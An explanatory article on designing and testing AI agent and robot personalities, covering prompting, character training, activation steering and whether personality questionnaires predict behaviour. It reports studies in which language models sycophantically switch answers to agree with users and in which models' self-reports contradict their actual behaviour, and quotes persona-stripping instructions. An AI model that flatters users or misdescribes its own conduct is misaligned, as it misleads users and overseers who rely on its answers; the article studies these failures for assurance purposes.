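# Safety and predictability of AI agents and robots with designed personalities

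## What is a designed personality, and what would show that it is safe?

A designed personality is a set of behavioural traits that a developer deliberately gives an AI agent and expects it to show across situations. An agent here is any software or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a chatbot that answers messages, a robot that carries dishes or a car that steers itself. Many developers now decide what their products are like to deal with, partly because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can adopt almost any manner of speaking on request.

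A trait is a lasting tendency in behaviour, such as warmth, caution or assertiveness. The term does not imply that the agent has feelings. A trait can appear differently in different situations, a point that *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) takes from personality psychology. A warm agent should answer a grieving user differently from one who is planning a trip, but it should respond consistently to each kind of situation. To establish a trait, a tester therefore has to watch the agent in several situations, because one friendly reply cannot reveal a pattern.

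A persona is the character that a language model presents in conversation, whether by default or on instruction. A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. The two are nearly the same in a plain chatbot, whose only actions are words, but they can differ in a robot. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found that the model typically does the high-level planning, turning a request into a sequence of steps, while conventional control techniques drive the motors. An instruction to be gentle may therefore change what the robot says without changing how hard it grips.

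Researchers often describe designed personalities using the Big Five, the standard traits psychologists use to describe human personality. Each trait is measured on a continuous scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

- Openness to experience is curiosity, imagination and a willingness to entertain new ideas.
- Conscientiousness is self-control, diligence and attention to detail.
- Extraversion is boldness, energy and a liking for company.
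- Agreeableness is kindness, sympathy and readiness to cooperate.
- Neuroticism is a proneness to anxiety, low mood and other unpleasant emotions.

Several of the robot projects in the review by Wang and colleagues condition a language model on the Big Five personality dimensions. These dimensions suit some products better than others. "Warm and deferential" is roughly high agreeableness, but an "assertive" car has no obvious place among them. Brennan and Cheong instead use five scales of their own, one of which runs from safety to efficiency. That scale has no close counterpart in the Big Five, and a safety engineer would probably ask about it first.

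### From chatbots to cars

Conversational companions are the simplest case because they only talk. *Mikasa* (2026) describes a companion with a fixed character, a middle-aged stage actor whose values and way of speaking do not fundamentally change when a user asks for something else. The argument for keeping the character fixed is that users can then form reliable expectations of the companion's tone and responses.

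General-purpose chatbots more often let the user choose the personality. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers presets that include Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical, and defines a personality as the style and tone of the replies. According to its help page, switching presets changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows. A user who has selected Friendly and asks for Python code still gets ordinary code. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers, lists the agent's "decision-making style" among the things a personality affects. In this case, the developer writes the personality into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's words. Both descriptions can be true, since an agent can decide differently without breaking any rule. But a personality that affects decisions needs more testing than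 one that affects only tone.

Social robots have bodies as well as personalities. Many of these studies use Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that speaks through a language model, and researchers typically set the model's character in a prompt. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts from ten such projects. Nine gave the robot an identity and six gave it a task, but none described what the robot could sense, how it could move or what information it could access. The ten were chosen to illustrate current practice, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The omission still matters because a model without this information can offer to do things the robot can't, such as watch a saucepan that is outside its cameras' view.

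A car can have a designed personality without being able to hold a conversation. Tesla's owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles for a system that steers the car while a driver supervises. Sloth, the default, keeps within the speed limit. Chill tends to use the slower lanes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often. An earlier version had three profiles, and InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that choosing either Average or Assertive also allowed the car to make illegal rolling stops, a function that Tesla later recalled.

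### A home-help robot, and the vocabulary of safety

To make the remaining terms concrete, suppose that a company sells a home-help robot for older people who live alone. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm, and it uses a language model to talk. It fetches and carries things, cleans the floor and gives reminders about medicine. The developer has made it warm, meaning patient, friendly and attentive, and deferential, meaning that it does what the resident asks without arguing. The resident is 84, walks with a frame and takes several medicines. She dislikes being told what to do, so the robot's deference is a large part of its appeal to her.

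A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a robot's moving arm, a wet floor, or a confident wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together. A robot can create a hazard even when all its motors work properly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to reason that the glass will fall.

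A safety limit is a bound on speed, force, distance or conduct that must hold whatever the agent's goal. The company might decide that the arm never moves faster than a quarter of a metre per second when a person is within reach, and that the robot never hands over medicine outside the prescribed schedule. An engineer can check the speed limit with a sensor. The medicine rule is much harder to enforce, because the robot has to recognise the box, track the time of the last dose and interpret "my little white ones" as the tablets.

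Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Suppose the specification requires the robot's arm to go slack on contact with a person, so that it cannot crush anyone. The company tests this a thousand times and the arm goes slack every time, which verifies the requirement. Then the resident, getting up from her chair, grabs the arm for balance. It goes slack and she falls. The robot met its specification, but the specification didn't account for people with walking frames, who grab things for balance every day.

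An assurance case combines such checks into a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use, so evidence that the robot can safely bring a cup of tea to an armchair does not support letting it help someone out of the bath. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a stated standard, and it covers only what the standard covers. Perlo and colleagues want governments to make both testing and certification mandatory for embodied AI.

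### Two meanings of "predictable"

People who work on these agents use "predictable" in two senses that are easily confused. A tester calls an agent predictable when past trials support a forecast of how often it will do something, such as the home-help robot spilling on about five of every thousand trips with a full cup. A resident standing next to the robot calls it predictable when she can anticipate its next action in time to respond, for example by waiting when it is about to turn left. The tester may need only a log file, but the resident has a second or two and has to go by what she can see, hear and understand of the machine.

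Tesla's speed profiles support a forecast about a whole journey but not about the next junction. A driver can reasonably expect more lane changes from Hurry than from Chill over a journey. Yet Tesla warns drivers never to predict when and where the car will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behaviour may look inconsistent from the driver's seat. Conversely, a robot arm that always pauses and points at an object before reaching for it is easy to anticipate, even if nobody has ever counted how often it drops things.

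Ashok and colleagues brought together 27 specialists in human-robot interaction in three discussion groups. The specialists doubted that a designed personality would help people nearby predict what a robot will do, the way knowing a friend's character helps them predict what the friend will do. One group wrote that people often miss subtle cues, and another that only the extremes come across clearly. This is opinion from a single workshop, but it bears directly on the home-help robot, whose deference is a subtle trait that the resident may notice only when it matters.

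### What the company would have to show

Imagine now that the company advertises its robot as safe to live with because it is warm and deferential. The slogan runs together five claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next:

1. The trait is present.
2. It lasts.
3. It predicts behaviour.
4. The behaviour is safe.
5. All this holds outside the laboratory.

An agent can sound as if it has a trait without acting on it. Brennan and Cheong separate style, which is how an agent sounds, from stance, which is what it recommends, refuses and does. They built seventeen characters on the same language model with the same tools, so that only the written description of the character differed, and gave them fifteen standard prompts. They looked closely at two of the characters, one sceptical and one earnest. When asked how to give honest feedback about a friend's weak novel, the two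 sounded nothing alike but gave largely the same advice. When asked about a colleague who keeps taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation, and the sceptic added that the user should document evidence before going to a manager. The shared model seems to have supplied the main advice, and the persona some of the details. Brennan and Cheong ran each prompt once per character, inside one long conversation, and treat the result as an illustration. Similarly, the robot in the resident's flat could reply "Of course, right away" in a kind voice when she asks it to stop cleaning, and still continue to clean.

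A trait that is present on delivery may later disappear. The company might replace the language model in an update, or months of conversation might shift the robot's manner. Traits can also change before anyone uses the system. When Brennan and Cheong moved a research assistant with six personas to a new development environment, they found that three of the six had been replaced by three that nobody had specified, apparently by an AI coding tool. Somebody therefore has to check what is actually installed on the home-help robot, as well as how it behaves.

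A trait predicts behaviour only if knowing about it improves a forecast. Suppose the robot fills in a personality questionnaire and scores high on agreeableness. The score helps the company predict whether the robot will abandon a job on request only if high-scoring robots do so more often than low-scoring ones, in situations the questionnaire didn't cover. This is why Brennan and Cheong score what agents do in set scenarios, and would use questionnaires mainly to measure how far an agent's description of itself differs from its behaviour.

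Even if all the earlier claims hold, the resident can still come to harm. Suppose she forgets one evening that she has taken her blood-pressure tablets and asks the robot to bring them. The robot has been deferential for a year, and it brings them, as anyone who knew its character would have predicted. Making it more consistently deferential would only make this outcome more certain. Preventing the harm requires a limit on the robot's conduct that overrides deference. Conversely, a robot too weak and slow to hurt anyone cannot cause crushing accidents whatever its personality, and its developer needs no argument from character to show this. The chain of claims matters when a developer offers the robot's personality as a reason to trust it.

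A robot may also behave differently in the resident's flat than it did in testing. Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap", in which models that learned in simulation often fail to act as intended in the physical world. Tests with real robots have a narrower version of this problem, because most of them are short. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence on robots with language models still consists of "snapshot" observations, which cannot capture how roles and trust change once a robot has become part of a household. The company may have tested its product in a mock apartment with good light, a level floor and healthy volunteers who spoke one at a time. The resident has a rug with a curled edge, a television that is always on, and a grandson who visits on Sundays and likes giving the robot orders. The developer made the robot deferential but never specified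 whom it should defer to.

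## How are traits put into an agent?

A company that wants its home-help robot to be warm and deferential can describe those traits in the system prompt. It can also retrain the robot's language model until it answers warmly by default, or leave the model as it is and alter its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. All three methods change what the robot says and plans. If the company also wants the robot's arm to move gently, it has to change the policy that controls movement.

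### A description in the system prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from all the text before it. If the system prompt, which is part of that text, describes a patient, friendly household assistant, the model is more likely to write patient, friendly replies. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, and the effect ends when the developer deletes the description.

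A single sentence in the prompt can be enough to give a language model a trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, put "You are" and a short description before each question they asked Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available Meta model with about eight billion weights. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly each answer expressed the intended trait, from 0 to 100. The average score was 87.9 for Big Five traits and 89.1 for impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie.

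*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) used a longer template that gives the assistant a name, describes it as a new AI system with a deep desire to express its core traits, lists those traits, and forbids it to disclose them. Including the name and the word "new" made it easier to get the model to adopt the character.

*Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) describes prompting as the most common way to give a model a personality. In a later lecture, *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert says prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable. One reason is that the model receives the user's words in the same stream of text as the developer's. Developers train models to give some sources priority. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, ranks system and developer instructions above the user's.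 But a model learns this ranking from examples, and no separate program enforces it. If a user tells a robot to drop its assigned personality and talk normally, the request conflicts with the developer's prompt, and the outcome depends on how the model was trained to weigh the two.

### Training a character into the model

Character training changes a model's weights so that it shows the trait without any description in its prompt. Anthropic introduced it for its Claude models in 2024, but the companies that use it have not published their full methods. Maiya and colleagues produced the first open version and released the code, data and trained models. They trained each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B) on 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving, a sycophantic and a deliberately malicious one.

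Each character starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A constitution for the home-help robot might include "I answer a repeated question as kindly as I did the first time" and "I do what the resident asks without arguing". The procedure trains the model on whatever the list contains, without checking whether a statement like the one about arguing is wise.

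The next stage is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answers a set of questions in character with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, for example Llama, answers the same questions without the constitution. For each question, the teacher's answer is marked as preferred and the student's as rejected. A standard technique, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

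Some of the questions came from a public collection. Maiya and colleagues wrote others to draw out each statement in the constitution, then used another model to generate more like them. The data averaged about 6 million tokens per character per model. It leaves out the teacher's instructions, so the student is trained only on questions and in-character answers, and learns to answer that way without being prompted to.

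After distillation, the student writes more training data about itself. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten reflective tasks, such as writing a diary entry or a Wikipedia-style biography, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one biography, a Llama model with a nonchalant character expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles that restated its constitution. Finally, they trained the model on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens.

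These transcripts are meant to fill in details that ten statements cannot cover. Maiya and colleagues found that the transcripts help, but did not vary their amount or source to learn why. A safety engineer might object that the model is now writing part of its own specification, and that nobody is likely to read 8 million tokens of it.

### Adding a direction while the model runs

Activation steering intervenes while the model is running and does not change its weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token. Steering relies on the finding that a trait often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers.

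To find the direction for warmth, a developer prompts the model to answer some questions warmly and then to answer the same questions coldly. The developer records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them within each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations for warm answers) − (average activations for cold answers)

Whatever the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels out. What remains is mostly the difference in warmth. When the model later answers a real user, the program adds this direction to the activations h at that layer:

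h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a layer used only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for warm answers and (1, 2) for cold ones. Subtracting the cold average from the warm one would give the direction (2, −1). At a strength of 0.5, steering would change an activation of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). Real layers use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. For each trait, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They combined each prompt with twenty questions and steered Llama at layer 15.

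The strength of steering is hard to choose. Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20 on fifty behaviours. As the value increased, the trait grew stronger, peaked at a low to moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. That average may include strengths no developer would choose, in which case it overstates how much careful steering reduces coherence. When Maiya and colleagues asked a Llama model steered towards sarcasm whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the answer degenerated into a long chain of hyphenated words in capital letters.

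The strength needed varies widely between models. To get similar answers, Maiya and colleagues needed 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, values they found by trial and error. (They computed the direction a little differently, as the main axis of variation in the activation differences.) The strengths probably vary because networks differ in the size of the numbers they pass between layers. Adding 4 to a number near 5 nearly doubles it but makes almost no difference to one near 5,000. Developers also can't predict how well steering will work from how sharply the two groups of examples differ. Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the two across the fifty behaviours.

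The results also depend on the kind of trait. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for Big Five traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak infer that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. The Big Five result is less reliable than the scores suggest, because the paper's own tests conflict. Personality traits scored well above characters such as pirates in the comparison with prompts, but in the test of different steering strengths they peaked lower than those characters and faded sooner.

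Researchers also use such directions, called persona vectors, to monitor a model's character. A variant called activation capping intervenes only when an activation falls below a set level.

### Which characters survive an instruction to stop?

*PersonaScope* points out that different methods often produce answers that look similar at first glance. Ordinary conversation therefore does not reveal how firmly a character is in place. To test this, Maiya and colleagues compared four ways of producing each character: a system prompt, steering, distillation alone, and full training with the self-generated data. Each version answered 500 questions, then answered them again with an added instruction to drop the character. The researchers used eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." and "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style."

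To measure how much of the character was left, they trained a classifier for each of the three base models. Each classifier is a small language model that predicts which of the 11 characters produced an answer. They trained it on ordinary answers from all four versions, given before any instruction to stop. Its F1 score, which counts both missed characters and false alarms, is 1 if every label is correct and about 0.09 if the labels are random.

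System prompts were brittle, and the added instructions often returned the model to the tone of a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average across the models, and full training improved on distillation alone. Qwen seems to be difficult in general. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes that its built-in personality is harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

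A second test compared only the two fine-tuned versions. The original model wrote the first answer in its usual voice, and the fine-tuned version then had to respond to "Tell me more". The version trained only by distillation often slipped back into the voice of the first answer, while the version also trained on self-generated data did so much less often. Maiya and colleagues also had a judge model compare pairs of answers and choose the more coherent one.

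| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me more", F1: distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| "Tell me more", F1: full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence: full training wins against a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Coherence: full training wins against steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Coherence: full training wins against distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

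The 56.5% for Gemma has a standard error of 6.2 points, so for that model a system prompt did about as well as full training. The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the teacher, and it may score answers that resemble its own more highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

The instructions to stop also test something narrower than resistance to attack. Some tell the model to respond in the way that feels most like itself, which a model with a trained character can obey by staying in character, while a prompted model obeys by dropping the role. Others plainly call for a neutral tone, so a model that stays sarcastic is ignoring a reasonable request. The reported score averages over all eight instructions, so a high score combines a changed default, which the developer wanted, with a failure to follow instructions, which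 the user may not want.

### A style for a policy that controls movement

Cars and robot arms need other methods, because their policies output steering angles and motor commands instead of words. One option is to change what the policy learns to value. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the developer decides what earns reward. For a car, the reward at each moment might be:

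reward = a × progress − b × closeness to other cars − c × harsh braking

Raising a, the weight on progress, makes the car more willing to pull into a small gap. Raising b, the weight on the penalty for cutting in front of other cars, makes it hang back. These weights are easy to read, but the developer can't tell from them what the car will do. A car with a large b will still cut in front of another if the reward for progress outweighs the penalty. If the weights are fixed during training, the developer has to retrain the policy to change the car's driving style.

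The alternative is to make style an input that can change during the drive. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a driving policy that takes a number between −1 and 1 along with information about the road. Zero is ordinary driving, negative values are more conservative and positive values are more aggressive. The user sets the number with a slider, whereas Tesla offers five named profiles.

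The policy learns by imitating people who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Liu and colleagues told the drivers to vary their style, for instance by sometimes turning left ahead of oncoming traffic and sometimes waiting. To avoid asking people to rate thousands of moments, the team wrote a rule that scores each moment for aggressiveness. The score rises when the car is going faster or the driver is pressing harder on the accelerator. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as the car gets closer to that vehicle and farther from the lane line.

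The rule only decides which of two moments, A and B, is more aggressive. From many such comparisons, the network learns a style value V for every combination of situation and action, using this formula:

probability that A is more aggressive than B = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The probability is 50% if the two values are equal and 88% if A's value is higher by 2. Training adjusts the values until these probabilities match the comparisons. This gives a continuous scale, whereas earlier methods had only a few categories.

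Style explains only part of how a person drives. On a roundabout, a driver's speed partly reflects aggressiveness, but the steering mostly keeps the car on the circle. The network therefore learns a second set of numbers for the remaining variation. During use, the program sets these numbers to zero and takes the style value from the slider.

In the simulator, higher values led the car to plan faster left turns and to overtake slower traffic instead of waiting behind it. Over 20 randomly generated scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 78.6% for a version with three fixed styles and 62.1% for one without the second set of numbers. An expert human driver completed all of it. Results varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 20 points for STAGE, so 20 scenarios are a small sample for ranking the methods. The results table also doesn't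 break down STAGE's figure by style value, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the car crashes more often at 1 than at −1. There is reason to suspect that it does, because the scoring rule counts closeness to other vehicles as part of the trait.

Liu and colleagues admit that one style value can feel different in different situations. The same setting might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver may have to keep adjusting the slider. This weakens the case for calling the style a trait, since a trait is supposed to carry over from one situation to the next.

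### What to inspect and what to test again

*Persona Cartography* describes prompting and steering as cheap but brittle, and training as possibly more robust but expensive and inflexible. For a tester, the differences look like this:

| Method | What a tester can inspect | How a user can undo the trait | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The whole text | Often by asking | The trait and the agent's other conduct, after any edit or change of model |
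| Character training | The constitution and training data, but not the trait itself in the weights | Harder by asking | Knowledge, untargeted traits and every new setting, after each round of training |
| Steering | The direction, the layer and the strength | Hard by asking on some models | The full range of strengths, for each new model |
| Reward weights | The formula | Not at all, unless the developer adds a control | Driving or movement as a whole, after retraining |
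| Style value | The scoring rule and the current setting | By moving the slider | The whole range of values in each kind of scene |

A readable document does not guarantee that a model will behave as described. Lambert contrasts a constitution, which is an ingredient of training, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the behaviour the company intends. Users can compare a model with the spec and treat any gap as a fault. A constitution gives them less basis for holding the developer to account, because the model's behaviour depends on how training turns out. With steering, testers can see the exact numbers that the program adds, but "warmth" is the developer's label for them, and testers can judge whether that label fits only from the model's answers.

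Users should be able to undo some traits but not others. A resident who finds her robot too chatty should be able to make it talk less, but the robot should not stop being cautious about medicines because her grandson asked it to talk normally. If a company puts both traits in the same system prompt, both are only weakly protected against such requests. If it trains both into the model, the resident may be unable to make the robot less chatty.

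Training can also change traits that the constitution doesn't mention. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked their models to adopt one of two traits without saying which they had chosen, and a judge identified the trait from each answer. They used about 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits. The constitutions listed only desired behaviour, but training also weakened opposing traits. The loving constitution, for instance, reduced arrogance. Those changes were welcome, but others may not be. *Character training side effects* looked for unintended changes by scoring models against constitutions other than their own. It found that prompts could have a similar effect to training, with somewhat stronger side effects, so developers who use prompts have to run these checks too.

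A model's knowledge should also be tested after character training. Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training has little or no effect on general capabilities unless the constitution calls for one, as the malicious character's did. Their results for Qwen don't fully support this. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, the original model scored 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for the loving character and 47.9% for a character meant to be candid and tell hard truths. Those drops are several times the standard error of about 1.2 points. However, the same two characters raised Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning by more than ten points, and neither lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score. A constitution's effect on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

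A change of setting can matter as much as a change of model. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, an independent test of the released models, moved ten of the characters from chat into a program where the model carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop and finally sends an email. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the models' ordinary chat answers, but only between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails. Models without character training scored close to chance, so some of the character survived. Part of the drop could reflect the difference between emails and chat, since the classifier had learned on chat. But much more of the character came through when the model drafted an email without the tools, so most of the loss seems to come from the tool loop. A home-help robot works in a loop of this kind, so a company that has confirmed the robot's patience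 only in conversation still has to test for it while the robot is carrying out tasks.

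## Do personality tests predict what an agent will do?

The quickest way to check an agent's personality is to give its language model a questionnaire written for people. The model rates its agreement with statements such as "I am patient with others" on a scale from 1 to 5. This takes minutes, whereas watching a home-help robot handle several hundred requests takes days. The quicker test is worthwhile only if its scores help predict what the robot does.

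### Reliability, validity and a correlation of 0.2

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated. It has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure and not something else, such as a habit of agreeing with every statement. It has predictive validity if its scores predict behaviour outside the test. A reliable test can lack both kinds of validity, just as a kitchen scale stuck at 200 grams gives the same reading whatever is on it.

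Psychologists often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the questions about one trait rise and fall together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions. If the answers are unrelated, the two variances are equal and α is 0, and if all the answers rise and fall together, α is 1. Alpha measures how well the answers agree when the questionnaire is given once, so a tester has to give it again to see whether the result repeats.

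Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r, between scores and behaviour. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation and leaves 96% unexplained. Suppose the company builds many versions of its robot, and on average they drop a job on request in 60 trials out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Guessing 60 for every version will typically give an error of 10. Using a questionnaire score that correlates at 0.2 with this behaviour reduces the typical error to 10 × √0.96, which is about 9.8.

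### Questionnaire answers against behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the questionnaire answers of 12 language models with their choices in behavioural tasks. Six of the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion weights. Each model took the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. To get a range of answers from each model, the team combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, making 27 runs. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.)

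The questionnaire answers were fairly stable. Han and colleagues compared six of the models with earlier versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That training cut the variability of the Big Five scores by 40% and of the self-regulation scores by 45%. Self-regulation also rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as it does in people.

The team then adapted tasks from psychology, which gave five measures of behaviour:

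- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost points.
- Stereotyping: the model pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", and the score shows how lopsided the pairing is.
- Overconfidence: the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the team compares with its accuracy.
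- Inconsistent confidence: the model reviews its answers and rates its confidence again, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the score is how often it switches.

Sycophancy is the nearest of these to the deference of the home-help robot.

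Han and colleagues used mixed-effects models to connect traits with tasks. These regressions estimate how behaviour changes with each trait score while giving every system prompt and temperature its own baseline. Without those baselines, the effect of a prompt that made all of a model's choices bolder could be mistaken for the effect of a trait. The team then checked whether each estimate had the same sign as the link known from research on people. For example, more agreeable people conform more, and people with better self-regulation take fewer risks.

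About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all links, agreement with the human direction was highest for agreeableness (62%) and lowest for neuroticism (45%). The smaller Llama and Qwen models agreed 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and the largest Qwen model 82%, but only the last was clearly better than chance.

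A personality score could predict behaviour without matching the human pattern. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, the opposite of the human pattern, a tester could still use the score. But the direction of the link differed between groups of models. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large models and less among the small ones, and both links were significant. A company that learned the rule on a small model and then upgraded to a large one would therefore predict a change in the wrong direction.

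The study has two weaknesses that could hide a real link between test scores and behaviour. Twenty-seven runs of one model differ much less than 27 people do, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores barely vary. The tasks may also be poor measures of the traits. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticises the whole field for this, because researchers often use behavioural tests that nobody has independently shown to reflect the trait, or that still look much like questionnaires.

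Han and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, each in three styles of prompt from earlier research, and tested whether they could detect the persona from a model's scores. Self-reported agreeableness made the agreeable persona easy to detect. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 35 to 80, depending on the style of prompt. For sycophancy, the factor was between 0.95 and 1.4, where 1 would mean no information. Risk-taking was equally uninformative about the self-regulated persona.

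The questionnaire result is unsurprising, because a prompt full of words for agreeableness nearly supplies the answers. The behavioural result matters more for the robot. In this study, a whole persona barely changed how often a model gave in to a user, even though Bas and Novak found that a single sentence could strongly change how a model's answers sound.

### Do narrower questions work better?

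Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Most of the same team addressed this objection in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which cites research in which the correlation between a person's trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variation. The Big Five are deliberately defined without reference to the situation. A generally cautious person may still bet heavily at cards, and a question about general caution would not reveal this.

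The second study therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. This theory traces an act to a person's attitude towards it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. Each question specifies a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, the model rates "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of a statement about being cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models and tested the models' risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The Theory of Planned Behavior questionnaire had two versions describing opposite policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain.

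When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the narrow questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Their average correlation with behaviour, excluding implicit bias, was 0.40. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, which explains less than 1% of the variation and is not distinguishable from zero. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

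When the models had personas, the Big Five scales were about as reliable as they are for humans, with an average alpha between 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 for humans. Unreliable scales therefore don't explain why the scores failed to predict behavior. The objection is partly right, since broad traits predict single acts poorly in anyone. But that is a reason to stop using Big Five scores as evidence about how a robot will behave, rather than to excuse their failure.

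The narrow questions predicted behavior much better when they were in the same conversation as the task. A language model can read its earlier answers, and a questionnaire about a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate sessions, so the model had no record of its answers. They also repeated this version with 30 different character descriptions in the prompt. The table gives the correlations for the narrow questions.

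| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared because the behaviour changed. The models almost never gave way to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but in a fresh session several of them switched their answers in 75% to 100% of cases. An auditor who asked those questions and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would have recorded very little of it in models that are highly sycophantic in ordinary use.

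For implicit bias, by contrast, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes made more stereotyped choices in both kinds of session. For honesty, most of the link between self-reports and behavior remained, but that figure needs some caution. The paper matches the honesty task to questions about attitude in its main text and to questions about control in an appendix, so it is unclear which match the team chose in advance.

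When the tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior across sessions. For the largest Qwen model, which had done best in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas made self-reports more varied and usually more stable, but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. These results all come from short text tasks, and Kocielnik and colleagues warn that agents that use tools over many steps may behave differently.

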